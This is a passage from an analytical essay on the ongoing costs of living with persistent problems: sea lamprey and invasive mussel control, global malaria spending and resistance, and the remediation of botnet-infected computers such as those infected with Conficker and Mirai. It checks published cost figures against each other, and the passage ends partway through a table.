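Lampreys also still kill about 10 million pounds of fish a year, down from 103 million at the peak, as WKAR's *Sea Lamprey Populations At Near Historic Lows In Lakes Michigan And Ontario* reports. At the C$30 a kilogram used in the commission's submission, these losses are worth around US$100 million a year, about three times the cost of control. That price is far more than a commercial fisher gets for most Great Lakes fish and presumably reflects what anglers spend to catch them, so using commercial prices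 would give a much smaller loss.

### Trading a barrier for yearly treatment

Adult lampreys swim up rivers to breed. A low dam that they cannot pass keeps the water upstream free of larvae, so crews don't need to treat it. The commission pays to build the dam once, then saves on chemicals and wages every few years.

Michigan Public's *EPA grant will fund barrier to stop spread of sea lamprey* reports a $2.1 million grant from the US Environmental Protection Agency towards a barrier on the Grand River at Grand Rapids, Michigan, that will protect more than 4,000 miles of river. Ethan Baker, the commission's chair, said the barrier would save about $2 million a year in lampricide treatment. The grant covers only part of the work, so at that rate the project would take longer to pay for itself than the year or so it would take to recover the grant.

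The price at which the barrier would still be worth building is easy to calculate. The commission assumes that barriers last 50 years, according to its tax filing on Impala's *Great Lakes Fishery Commission* page. A saving of S dollars a year for n years has a present value of

PV = S × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r.

With S at $2 million and n at 50, the limit is about $51 million at a discount rate of 3% and $28 million at 7%. A $30 million barrier would therefore be a good investment at 3% and a slightly bad one at 7%. Repair costs would lower both limits. If the barrier also saved fish by blocking lampreys that would have survived treatment, both limits would be higher.

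Baker's $2 million is consistent with another of the commission's figures. According to the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (2024), Michael Siefkes, the commission's director of lamprey control, told Canadian senators that about 500 barriers protect more than 50,000 km of habitat and save about $17 million a year in treatment, or about $340 per kilometre. At that rate, treating the Grand River's 4,000 miles (6,400 km) would cost $2.2 million a year.

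The commission claims in its submission to Canada that every ten barriers save C$8.8 million a year, or C$880,000 each, far more than the average of $34,000 from Siefkes' numbers. At that rate, all 500 barriers would avoid C$440 million of treatment a year, ten times the cost of the whole lamprey programme. The ten barriers in the submission may be exceptionally important, but their saving cannot be typical.

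A new barrier reduces spending the next year if crews now treat the water upstream. But where an old dam already blocks the lampreys, as many do, replacing it only prevents a future increase. In its submission, the commission describes much of the infrastructure as deteriorating and warns that neglect could add tens of millions of dollars a year in lampricide costs.

Siefkes told the senators that heavier rain and floods already threaten the barriers and can let lampreys over the top. Owners of old dams sometimes want to remove them so that native fish can move upstream again. The commission hopes to avoid that conflict with FishPass, a structure near Traverse City that will let selected fish through and keep lampreys out. According to Michigan Public, construction should finish next year.

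### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration fired probationary federal workers, including more than a dozen on the lamprey programme, and froze seasonal hiring. Treatment normally runs from April to October, so the agencies had only weeks to find replacements. CBC's *U.S. firings reversed, yet Great Lakes sea lamprey fight faces uphill battle* reported that the administration had been ordered to reinstate the workers and that the season would go ahead, but late. Outdoor News' *Staffing for sea lamprey control program is back on track* reported that the administration had also lifted the freeze on seasonal hiring.

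The Great Lakes Commission, which is separate from the fishery commission, said the programme could rehire three dozen workers. That is more than were fired, probably because it includes seasonal staff. The Great Lakes Commission's *Trump cuts threaten Great Lakes Sea Lamprey Control Program* (2025) reports that by November the government had reversed many of the year's cuts and the programme had full funding for 2026, but that the programme's future remained uncertain.

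The fishery commission estimated that the staffing cuts would have cost more than $200 million in lost fishing potential. Field control costs about $26 million a year, so by this estimate cancelling a season would have cost the region about eight times what it saved the two governments.

The pandemic provides a check on the estimate that a season with little or no control would cost $200 million. Travel restrictions sharply reduced treatment in 2020 and 2021, and lamprey numbers in Lake Ontario then rose more than tenfold, according to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Noxious Sea Lampreys Took Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic, New Study Finds* (2025). *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback* (Caroffino and Siefkes, 2026) puts the economic loss at nearly $90 million for Lake Ontario and nearly $270 million for all the lakes. That is about $135 million for each of the two seasons of partial control,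 which makes the $200 million estimate believable.

24noticias' *Lampreias e mexilhões invasores ameaçam os Grandes Lagos*, a Portuguese summary of a CNN report from 2026, gives the commission's estimate of the pandemic loss as about $2 billion. That is more than seven times the figure that the commission's own director of lamprey control published the same year. The two figures may measure different things, such as the value of the fish alone and the value of all the business that depends on them. The smaller figure is safer to use because it comes with a breakdown by lake.

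Even the smaller estimate of the loss is much larger than the amount saved by reducing control. Cancelling two full seasons would have saved about $52 million, and the actual saving was less because some control continued. Even if Caroffino and Siefkes overestimated the loss by a factor of three, it would still exceed the saving.

The damage from a missed season of treatment is delayed because lamprey larvae that escape it have to change into their parasitic form, enter the lake and feed for 12 to 18 months before they return as adults. Barber and Van Kempen therefore compare each year's treatment with the number of adults two years later. A government that cuts the programme saves money at once, but anglers notice the wounds on their fish only after the next budget has passed.

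### Setting the bill against the fishery

Advocates of the programme usually justify its cost by the value of the fishery. That value has changed a good deal:

- In 2002 the Fish and Wildlife Service called the fishery a $4 billion industry.
- In 2015 Gaden gave $7 billion a year.
- In 2023 US Representative Debbie Dingell told the Canadian House committee that it was more than $8 billion.
- In October 2024 the commission's science director, Andrew Muir, told the Senate committee that it was nearly $8 billion.
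- In April 2025 the commission's press release gave $5.1 billion.

The commission must have switched to a different estimate, because the fishery did not lose a third of its value in six months. The number of jobs it claims also fell, from 75,000 to 35,000. The new figure of $5.1 billion measures economic output, which includes what anglers spend on boats, fuel and hotels. If the fish disappeared, many anglers would spend that money on something else, so the region would lose less than $5.1 billion.

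Lamprey control costs $31 million a year, which is 0.6% of the $5.1 billion fishery, or about $6 for each of the 5 million anglers who visit the lakes. Comparing that cost with the whole fishery assumes that every dollar of the fishery depends on lamprey control. Caroffino and Siefkes claim that the fishery would collapse within a decade without it, and lake trout catches fell by 98% during the original invasion. But a total loss is less likely because anglers are willing to switch to other species.

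The commission's estimates of its return on spending are even further apart. Gaden told Michigan Public that $20 million a year brought a direct benefit of about $1 billion, or $50 for each dollar. According to the Daily News, the commission claims that every $1.4 million spent yields about $4.9 million in direct gains, or $3.50 for each dollar. The pandemic losses suggest a return of at least $5 for each dollar. Control is worth its cost at any of these rates, but only the higher ones would justify a large expansion on their own. The commission also has an obvious interest in the higher estimates.

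Gaden also explained why nobody plans to eradicate sea lampreys from the lakes. He told WKAR that removing the last mating pair would be "astronomically expensive, far more costly than the value of the fishery". He gave no figure, so the remark is better read as a judgement than as an estimate. In Great Lakes Now's *Modern sea lamprey control pits technology against the invaders* (2022), he was more cautious, saying that chasing the last pair would be incredibly difficult and expensive "even if it were possible". He added that current technology does not allow complete eradication. The obstacle is therefore partly technical, and a price for eradication would mean little until someone develops a suitable method.

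### Mussels and their many payers

Zebra and quagga mussels reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s in the ballast water of cargo ships. They attach in dense layers to hard surfaces, including the insides of pipes and the screens over water intakes. No poison yet kills them across a whole Great Lake without killing much else, so pipe owners protect their own equipment with chlorine, filters, coatings and regular scraping.

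This spending differs from the lamprey budget in what it protects as well as in who pays. A lampricide treatment protects fish throughout a lake, while a power station that chlorinates its intake protects only its own pipes.

O'Neill (1997), in *Economic Impact of Zebra Mussels*, reported on a 1995 survey of facilities across 35 US states and three Canadian provinces. The 339 facilities with zebra mussel expenses had spent about $69 million since 1989, an average of about $205,000 each. Nuclear power stations had spent the most, averaging about $787,000 each, compared with $214,000 for drinking water plants and $146,000 for fossil fuel power stations.

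These averages are totals for up to seven years, though other writers sometimes repeat them as yearly costs. Spread evenly over seven years, $205,000 is about $29,000 a year. The averages also include only facilities that had spent something, so multiplying them by the number of all water users would overstate the total cost.

Connelly, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) dealt with that second problem in *Economic Impacts of Zebra Mussels on Drinking Water Treatment and Electric Power Generation Facilities*. They sent questionnaires to power companies and water plants throughout the mussels' North American range, but only 31% of the power companies and 41% of the water plants replied. Utilities with a mussel problem might have been more likely to reply, so the team phoned a sample of those that had not and adjusted for the one difference they found.

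About 36% of the facilities had suffered an economic impact. The researchers estimated a total cost of $267 million across the whole range from 1989 to 2004 (95% confidence interval $161 million to $467 million), or about $17 million a year. The yearly cost per facility fell from $44,000 early in an infestation to $30,000 later, as operators finished installing equipment and learned which treatments worked. Later costs were still about two-thirds of the early ones, so most of the cost was recurring.

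The estimate leaves out factories, marinas, boat owners and households, and any harm to the lakes. Its data are more than twenty years old, and quagga mussels have since spread into reservoirs in the American West. It is still much more reliable than the numbers in most articles about mussels.

### Where the billions come from

In the early 1990s, when the mussels were spreading quickly and few facilities had dealt with them, forecasters warned that they could cost about $5 billion over the following decade. Connelly and colleagues looked at what power and water companies had actually paid and concluded that such early predictions may have been excessive.

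A figure of $1 billion a year later became popular, and many writers took it from Pimentel, Zuniga and Morrison (2005). Their paper, *Update on the environmental and economic costs associated with alien-invasive species in the United States*, gives it as the combined cost of damage and control. Pimentel and his colleagues did not survey water users themselves, but cited a US Army Corps of Engineers web page.

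The figure of $1 billion a year is implausibly high for clearing pipes alone. At $30,000 for each affected facility, reaching it would take more than 33,000 facilities. It is also about 60 times the yearly average that Connelly and colleagues found for power and water companies, the two groups that earlier research had identified as the hardest hit. Losses to fisheries, property and recreation could add a great deal, but then the $1 billion would be mostly damage and would need separate evidence. The survey is a better source for the cost of mussel control, if cited with its date and coverage.

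### Keeping mussels out of the West

In the western United States, where many waters are still free of mussels, governments pay for a larger part of the work. Boats carry mussels overland between lakes, so states run roadside stations where inspectors check hulls and wash them with hot water. The federal contribution is small. To prevent the spread of quagga and zebra mussels, Eastman lists $3.5 million in each of the Fish and Wildlife Service's 2024 and 2026 budgets and the House bill for 2027.

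One failure can cost as much as that entire budget line. After Idaho officials found quagga larvae in the Snake River in September 2023, the state spent about $3 million treating a stretch of the river with a copper-based poison. Inspectors found quagga mussels there again a year later, and the state paid for a second treatment, though officials had planned to eradicate the mussels with one.

California now also has to pay for the golden mussel, an Asian species that officials found at the Port of Stockton in October 2024, its first known appearance in North America. It clogs pipes much as zebra and quagga mussels do, but it tolerates water with less calcium than they need to build their shells. Reservoirs that had seemed safe because of their soft water are therefore at risk, and their owners have begun to inspect boats, quarantine them or turn them away.

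Stockton is on the edge of the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, and pumps and canals carry water from the Delta to cities and farms across much of California. The cost will fall on the agencies that run those canals, the local water districts and irrigators they supply, and boat owners who wait for a quarantine to end. As in the Great Lakes, most of it will appear in water bills and maintenance accounts.

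## What does the world spend each year on living with malaria?

Malaria, a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes, is still endemic in 80 countries. Spending on it is easier to track than spending on invasive species because the World Health Organization (WHO) totals it every year. According to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025), governments and donors put $3.9 billion into fighting malaria in 2024, when there were about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths. Addeh (2026), in *Gavi Secures $214m to Reverse Malaria Vaccine Funding Cuts*, was still citing those case and death figures at the end of November 2026.

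The spending comes to about $14 per case. WHO estimates 64 cases for every 1,000 people at risk, which implies that about 4.4 billion people are at risk and the world spends 89 cents a year on each. Countries in WHO's African Region, where 94% of cases occur, received $2.24 per person at risk, while those in its South-East Asia Region received 5 cents. The $2.24 figure is too low, because WHO could not tell which countries received $813 million of American money. If all of it went to Africa, the figure would be just under $3.

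### How WHO arrives at $3.9 billion

About $1.7 billion of the total comes from the governments of countries with malaria. WHO starts with what national malaria programmes say they spent, uses their budgets where they report no spending, and fills the remaining gaps with estimates. It then adds the cost of treating patients in public clinics and hospitals, which it calculates roughly as follows:

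cost of care = estimated cases × share treated at each type of facility × cost of treatment there.

Under this method, if cases in a country rise by 10%, the calculated cost of care also rises by 10%. The country then appears to be investing more in malaria control when it is only treating more patients.

WHO counts money from abroad using aid databases and the accounts of large donors and of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools contributions from many governments and passes them on as grants. Where donors' 2024 payments to bodies like the Global Fund were not yet known, WHO used the 2023 figures.

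The total therefore mixes budgets with actual spending. The most doubtful item is the same $813 million, which the United States allocated to its own malaria projects abroad for 2024. The US government later suspended or cancelled many global health projects, and WHO warns that the money may be paid out over several years. Actual spending in 2024 may have been well below $3.9 billion.

The total excludes patients' own spending. It also excludes research on drugs, vaccines and insecticides, which cost another $736 million in 2024.

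### What $9.3 billion was meant to buy

WHO compares the $3.9 billion with an estimated need of $9.3 billion a year by 2025. The estimated need rises to $10.3 billion in 2030. Both estimates come from a 2021 update of WHO's global malaria strategy, which aimed to cut the rates of cases and deaths by at least 75% between 2015 and 2025, and by 90% by 2030. They cover prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the running of national programmes.

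The 2025 goal was 14.8 cases per 1,000 people at risk and 3.7 deaths per 100,000, or about 65 million cases and 165,000 deaths a year among the 4.4 billion people at risk. Even with full funding, the world would have been spending more than twice as much as it does now and would still have had about a quarter of today's cases.

Raising $9.3 billion now would not produce that result within a year. The plan's estimate was based on spending reaching $6.8 billion in 2020 and cases falling from 2015. The case rate has instead risen by 8.5%, so programmes have to reduce it by more than the estimate allowed for.

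The world raised 36% of the money it needed for malaria, after adjusting for inflation. WHO's figure is 42% because it compares spending in 2024 dollars with a target in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 16% between those years, so the target would be about $10.8 billion in 2024 prices.

### Who pays

WHO credits money that passes through the Global Fund to the governments that gave it. On that basis, two payers provide most of the total.

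| Source of funds | Share, 2010–2024 | Amount in 2024 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments of countries with malaria | 33% | $1.7 billion | 44% |
| United States | 37% | $1.4 billion | 36% |
| UK, France, Germany, Japan and Canada | 20% | nearly $0.4 billion | 10% |
| Other donors | 10% | $0.3 billion | 8% |

In a slide summary, WHO describes the change as endemic countries "increasing their share to 44%". In the full text, WHO more cautiously attributes the increase to higher reported spending in a few countries, some of it unusually high, to variation in how donors report, and to smaller contributions from several rich countries. A share can rise just because other funders give less, so one year at 44% is weak evidence that countries with malaria are becoming self-reliant.

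Poorer countries also depend more on aid. Upper-middle-income countries pay for about 90% of their malaria work themselves, while WHO's figures put the share at 56% for low-income countries. That 56% is high partly because the calculation leaves out the untraced American money.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration ordered a 90-day review of all foreign aid and froze payments for projects already under way. In July it dissolved USAID, the agency that had handled most US malaria aid. It also cancelled most foreign aid awards, though the State Department has reinstated some.

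Worldwide aid for health fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, and American health aid fell by 67%. WHO has not yet published malaria spending for 2025. If US malaria funding also fell by 67%, it would have dropped from $1.4 billion to less than $0.5 billion, reducing the world total by almost a quarter. The United Kingdom, the second-largest donor, will cut its whole aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income starting in 2027.

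The Global Fund's malaria disbursements had already fallen to $1.2 billion in 2024, the lowest since 2015, partly because grants tend to pay out less towards the end of a cycle. Jaishree Raman, who heads a malaria research laboratory in South Africa, wrote for allAfrica that the fund's country allocations for 2026–2028 are on average 18% lower than before. Those allocations also cover AIDS and tuberculosis, but if malaria funding fell by the same proportion, the $1.2 billion would shrink by about $216 million a year.

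National programmes responded by protecting the people at highest risk and cutting back elsewhere. Raman reports that they scaled back bed net distribution, preventive drugs and surveys, and that work towards elimination is no longer a priority. WHO found in March and April 2025 that a third of countries were critically short of medicines and other health products. Emergency help kept most net campaigns and seasonal drug campaigns on schedule, but countries cancelled or postponed most of their planned surveys, which will make the effects of the cuts harder to measure.

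The evidence so far is mixed. Raman links the cuts to rising case numbers in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. Mozambique had 55% more cases in the first six weeks of 2026 than a year earlier, but Raman also describes severe flooding there, which would have increased malaria even without the cuts.

Other countries reported large improvements. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that cases fell 32% and deaths fell 44% between 2024 and 2025. In Malawi, cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026).

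These are counts of reported cases and deaths, which can differ greatly from WHO's estimates. Burkina Faso recorded about 3,500 malaria deaths in 2024, while WHO's figures imply about 16,500. The falls may still be real, but they do not show that the cuts were harmless. Malawi's malaria programme attributes much of the country's fall to nets it handed out in 2024 and 2025. Countries usually replace their nets every three years, so people can go on sleeping under nets that donors bought before the cuts. As with lampreys, the damage comes some time after the saving.

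Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, also had to cut back. It had planned to support malaria vaccination for 85% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission, but lowered the target to 70% for the period to 2030. allAfrica's *Gavi Seeks Sh28bn Grant to Expand Malaria Vaccination in Africa* attributes the reduction to financial constraints. A philanthropic grant of up to $214 million would restore the 85% target if Gavi's board approves it. The US government froze its contributions to Gavi in 2025 but has since promised to restore $600 million, according to Semafor's *US reinstates global vaccine program after freezing funding last year*.

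### Costs outside the total

Families pay for a good deal of malaria treatment themselves. In household surveys from 21 African countries, a median of 36% of young children treated for fever went to private providers, such as pharmacies and drug sellers. Patients at public clinics may still pay for transport, and for medicine when the clinic has run out.

If families paid an average of $3 per case for medicine, fees and fares, the world's 282 million cases would cost them about $850 million a year, more than the United States allocated to its own malaria projects. The $3 is an assumption, and the real average varies widely between countries, but WHO reports that the aid cuts increased what patients pay. Families therefore paid part of what donors appeared to save.

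Malaria also makes people lose working time. Dillon, Friedman and Serneels (2021), in *Health Information, Treatment, and Worker Productivity*, studied this on a sugarcane plantation in Nigeria that paid workers by the amount they cut. They offered workers malaria testing and treatment in random order, then compared those who had received the offer with those still waiting. The offer raised earnings by about 10% over the following weeks. Because the order was random, this is good evidence for these workers, but it can't be extended to everyone at risk. In Africa malaria is most dangerous to small children, and much of the lost work is probably time parents spend looking after them.

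The effects on economic growth could be much larger but are much less certain. *The Economic Burden of Malaria* (Gallup and Sachs, 2001) compared growth across countries between 1965 and 1990. After allowing for initial poverty, economic policy, tropical location and life expectancy, it found that income per person grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in countries with intensive malaria. Over 25 years, that gap would leave income per person more than a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been.

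The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect. Malaria makes countries poorer, but poor countries also have less money for nets, clinics and drainage. Weak government or war could cause both high malaria and slow growth. The estimate also overlaps with the other two, because slower growth partly consists of lost work and household money spent on treatment. Adding all three would count some losses twice.

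None of these estimates includes a value for the deaths. The $3.9 billion that WHO counts as malaria spending comes to about $6,400 for each of the 610,000 deaths. If preventing a death is worth more than that, the residual damage from deaths alone is larger than the spending. Governments in rich countries routinely value a prevented death in the millions of dollars when they assess safety rules, and estimates for low-income countries are also usually well above $6,400.

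### Paying more to stand still

Protecting the same number of people from malaria can become more expensive because mosquitoes and parasites evolve resistance. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists biological resistance and shrinking aid among the reasons Africa is missing its targets.

A standard bed net carries a *pyrethroid*, an insecticide that kills mosquitoes when they land on it. Mosquitoes that survive it pass on their resistance, and as resistance spreads, the nets lose much of their effect beyond being a physical barrier. Between 2020 and 2024, 48 of the 53 countries that reported tests for pyrethroid resistance found it in at least one place.

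Manufacturers first added piperonyl butoxide to nets to make resistant mosquitoes more vulnerable to pyrethroids. They later developed nets with a second active ingredient that either kills mosquitoes in a different way or disrupts their growth and reproduction. WHO strongly recommended these two-ingredient nets in 2023. Their share of net shipments rose from 8% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, while that of standard nets fell from 45% to 23%.

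WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that newer nets made up 84% of all new nets distributed. In the annual data, however, 84% is their share of 2024 shipments to sub-Saharan Africa, and their share of shipments worldwide is 77%. National programmes also hand out nets months after they arrive, and 41% of the nets they distributed in 2024 were still standard ones.

Large buyers have recently paid roughly $2 for a standard net and about $2.70 for a newer type with two active ingredients. At those prices, the 87 million dual-ingredient nets shipped in 2024 cost about $61 million more than standard nets would have, or less than 2% of world malaria spending. The difference matters more to a country with a fixed budget. With $10 million, it could buy 5 million standard nets but only 3.7 million dual-ingredient nets. That would leave 2.6 million fewer people with a net, at one net for every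 two people.

Indoor spraying crews coat the inside walls of houses with insecticide, and they can switch between several chemical classes to slow resistance. The number of people protected by spraying fell from 118 million in 2014 to 48 million in 2024, a decline WHO attributes in large part to cost.

Drug resistance has already multiplied the price of malaria treatment once. For decades the standard medicine was chloroquine, at about 10 cents a course. When it stopped working, countries switched to combinations based on artemisinin, a fast-acting drug from a Chinese plant. The US Institute of Medicine's *Saving Lives, Buying Time* (2004) put the price of these at about $2 a course. Prices have since fallen but remain above 10 cents.

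The combinations pair artemisinin with a slower partner drug that kills the remaining parasites. Scientists have confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin in Eritrea, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and suspect it in four more African countries. Partial resistance means that artemisinin clears parasites more slowly, leaving more for the partner drug to kill. The treatments usually still cure patients. In 15 of 185 African studies since 2015, the most widely used combination failed in more than 10% of patients, the level at which WHO advises a change of drug. Several of those studies had flaws, such as unsupervised evening doses.

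Countries can delay further resistance by using several drug combinations at once, and researchers are testing triple combinations and drugs without artemisinin. These measures add to the cost of buying drugs, training staff and monitoring patients. National programmes distributed 260 million treatment courses in 2024, so every extra 50 cents per course would add $130 million a year.

Countries may also need to replace their malaria tests. Most rapid tests detect a protein that some parasites no longer make because they have lost the gene for it, so a patient infected with these parasites can test negative. WHO advises countries to switch tests once this causes more than 5% of results to be false negatives. Djibouti, Eritrea and Ethiopia have done so.

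### Getting more for the money

A more expensive tool can still make malaria control cheaper, because the useful measure is the money spent per death or case prevented.

If delivery costs $1.50 per net, a standard net costs $3.50 in all and a newer dual-ingredient net costs $4.20, or 20% more. The newer net is the better buy if it prevents over 20% more infections. In a trial in Tanzania that *The Lancet* published in 2022, Mosha and colleagues found malaria after two years in 46% of children in villages with standard nets and 26% of children in villages with nets that combined a pyrethroid with chlorfenapyr. Even if every child would have been infected without a net, the newer nets prevented 37% more infections than the standard ones.

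Part of that advantage only restores protection lost to resistance. A programme that switches nets pays more for protection that a $2 net once provided, but keeping the old nets would cost more per infection prevented.

Health workers gave seasonal preventive malaria drugs to about 54 million children per round in 2024, up from 0.2 million in 2012. In a pilot in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, introducing the first malaria vaccine reduced deaths from causes other than injury by 13% and hospital admissions for severe malaria by 22% among children of eligible age. Many children in the pilot areas did not receive all four doses, so better coverage could bring larger benefits.

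Vaccines are also getting cheaper. In November 2025 Gavi and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, announced a deal to lower the price of the newer vaccine, R21, from about $4 to $2.99 a dose, saving about $4 for each child who receives all four doses. Vaccination programmes in 25 countries aim to protect 10 million children a year, so the price cut could eventually save up to $40 million a year.

Three rough calculations show how much the cost of preventing a death can vary:

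- WHO estimates that malaria control prevented more than a million deaths in 2024. Dividing $3.9 billion by a million gives $3,900 per death.
- A modelling study that WHO cites credits the US malaria programme with preventing 107,000 deaths in a year. Set against the $813 million allocation for 2024, that is about $7,600 per death.
- Gavi warned that lower vaccination rates after the US funding cut could cost 19,000 lives, according to Semafor's *US aid cuts threaten global malaria fight* (2026). If the $214 million grant prevented all of those deaths, it would cost about $11,300 for each.

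The first figure is probably too low, because WHO compares today's death rates with those of 2000 and acknowledges that rising incomes and urbanisation also helped lower them. The third leaves out what countries pay towards the vaccines and the savings from fewer hospital admissions. It also measures the cost of extending protection to more children, whereas the first is the average cost of all protection so far, which a donor can't use to work out how many lives the next million dollars would save.

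## What does it cost to keep clearing infected computers?

Unlike people with malaria, who feel ill and look for treatment, the owner of a computer in a botnet may notice nothing, because the machine is being used to send spam to strangers or attack other people's websites. Someone else has to find the infection and then persuade the owner to remove it, which security specialists call *remediation*. Researchers have measured how well remediation works on real networks, but most published prices are more than ten years old, and no agency adds up a worldwide total as WHO does for malaria.

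### Who does what, and who pays

Clearing infected computers starts with finding them. Defenders run *sinkholes*, which are servers that infected machines connect to instead of their controller, and *honeypots*, which are decoy devices that record attacks. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation combines this data and sends network operators daily reports listing the infected addresses on their own networks. Antivirus companies and Microsoft also find infections with software on the machines themselves, and often remove them without the owner having to do anything.

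A sinkhole records an infected device's internet address, but only the internet provider can look up which customer was using it. Most infections are on the networks of consumer providers. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) put the share at around 80%. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues) later found a share of more than 87% for Mirai, malware that infects cameras, video recorders and routers.

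The provider then notifies the customer, usually by email. It can also isolate the connection in a *walled garden*, which blocks most of the internet and redirects the customer's browser to a page of instructions. The European provider that Çetin and colleagues studied let isolated customers reach only 41 domains, including antivirus sites, webmail and online banks. The owner has to clean the infected device. On a PC, that means either stopping the malware, deleting every copy and removing the instructions that restart it, or reinstalling the operating system.

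| Step | Who usually does it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sinkhole operators, researchers, software companies | Donors, governments, software buyers |
| Identify | Internet provider | Internet provider |
| Notify | Internet provider, sometimes with a national centre | Internet provider, taxpayers |
| Isolate | Internet provider | Provider (help desk), customer (lost service) |
| Clean | Owner, technician or automatic tool | Owner, software companies |

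A provider has little reason to help clean up infected computers, because most of the benefit goes to strangers. Clayton's *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?* (2010) cited an estimate that a provider made about $60 a year in profit from each customer and spent about $50 on a single support call, so one call about malware could use up most of a year's profit. Isolating infected computers leads to more such calls. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reported that isolation cost providers considerably more than notification alone, and that providers that used it isolated only a minority of affected customers.

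### What one clean-up has cost

The available prices run from about 2003 to the early 2010s, so they are historical. They also cover different amounts of work.

| Item | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One help-desk call | $20–40 | Clayton |
| Notifying one customer through Germany's national centre | about €6 | Calculated from Anderson and colleagues |
| Shortest realistic home visit by a technician in Luxembourg | about $52 | Clayton |
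| Clean-up by a technician for a US cable customer | $89.95 | Clayton |

The German figure is the centre's cost of about €2 million, for set-up and the first year, divided by the 315,518 people it notified. Fewer than 1% of them needed help by phone, because most ran an automatic tool. The centre reached only about a quarter of infected users, but Anderson and colleagues expected that notifying every infected user would still cost well under €10 million.

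Offices can pay far more than households to clean each computer. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, found prices of $79 to $299 for a home computer, but described a case in Schwerin, Germany, where the estimate was €130,000, or about $1,000 per PC. The budget already included €150,000 to replace those old machines. Some households also choose replacement; in a 2006 American survey that Clayton cites, 8% of those with a virus problem bought a new computer.

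Clayton's own proposal was for governments to subsidise clean-up as a public health measure. Customers who could not clean their machines would pay a contractor $30, and the government would cover the rest of an assumed cost of $70. He expected contractors to bid less than the remaining $40, because the work would bring them customers for other products. In his model, the lowest worthwhile bid is

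bid = (1 − n)(C − e − vV) − nN − fF.

C is the $70 cost and e is the customer's $30. A proportion n of customers (5%) buy a new computer instead, and the contractor makes a profit N of $100 on each. Of the others, a proportion v (half) buy antivirus software, at a profit V of $42. fF is the expected profit from later sales, which Clayton puts at $4 per customer. He calculates a bid of $11.05. His listed values give $9.05, and later sales would have to be worth $2 per customer to produce the published result, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

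Clayton assumed that 1% of computers would need cleaning each month and that half of their owners would use the scheme. The government would then subsidise six clean-ups a year for every 100 computers, at a cost of about 66 cents per computer.

The work would cost much more than the subsidy. Six clean-ups at $70 come to $420, or $4.20 per computer across 100 computers, and customers would cover much of the difference through their fees and purchases. The $4.20 excludes publicity, audits and the time people spend cleaning their own machines. American consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the same work would cost more than $6 today. The amount of work has probably changed even more, since phones have replaced many PCs and software now updates itself more often.

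Anderson and colleagues estimated that users spend much more, $500 million a year in the United Kingdom, where about 1.1 million households had a machine in a botnet during 2010. That is roughly $450 per infected household, several times what a technician charges. They based the estimate on an American consumer survey that included the price of replacement computers, and they called the survey's reliability highly questionable. Their worldwide figure of $10 billion is the British one scaled up by economic output, so it is no more reliable.

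### Conficker, six years later

The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, just after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. In early 2009 an industry group took over most of the domains used to send the worm instructions, and the attackers later abandoned the worm. The number of infected machines then depended almost entirely on how fast people cleaned or replaced them.

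In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole's logs to track that number in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Many providers give customers a new address every day or so, which makes one machine look like several. To limit this overcounting, the researchers counted the distinct addresses seen in an average hour. They divided that count by the number of broadband subscribers, then fitted a curve for each country that rises to a peak and then falls at a constant percentage rate.

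Infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the patch. At 37% a year, the number halves about every 18 months, so a million infections would take almost 15 years to fall below a thousand.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to speed up cleanup. Asghari and colleagues compared seven countries with long-running programmes, including Germany, Japan and Finland, with other countries. They found no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker infections, though with only seven countries in the group, they could have missed a modest effect. Staff in Germany also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before its centre opened.

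Providers may have ignored the centres' reports because the botnet no longer had a controller. Asghari and colleagues consider ignoring them a mistake. A machine that still has Conficker is missing years of security updates, so other criminals can infect it too. About 15% of the IP addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs over the same six weeks. The overlap was 6% in a day-by-day comparison, which reduces the error from computers changing addresses.

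Countries' wealth in technology and their levels of software piracy mattered far more than the centres did. Together they explained 78% of the variation in peak infection rates, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

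At Clayton's figure of $70 each, cleaning the last million machines would have cost $70 million. That is cheap for ending the problem, but it assumes someone could find the owners and get them to cooperate. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored their notices and that others' machines were reinfected soon after cleaning. As with lampreys, the last infections are likely to be the most expensive to remove.

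### Isolating customers with Mirai

Çetin and colleagues tested a stronger measure than notification: isolating infected customers in a walled garden. They studied 220 Mirai-infected customers of one European provider, 123 of them in a randomised trial that ran from November 2017 to April 2018. The provider isolated and notified 40 of these 123, emailed another 40 and told a control group of 43 nothing for 14 days. The other 97 customers in the study had gone through the walled garden earlier, with an older version of the instructions.

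| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, new instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
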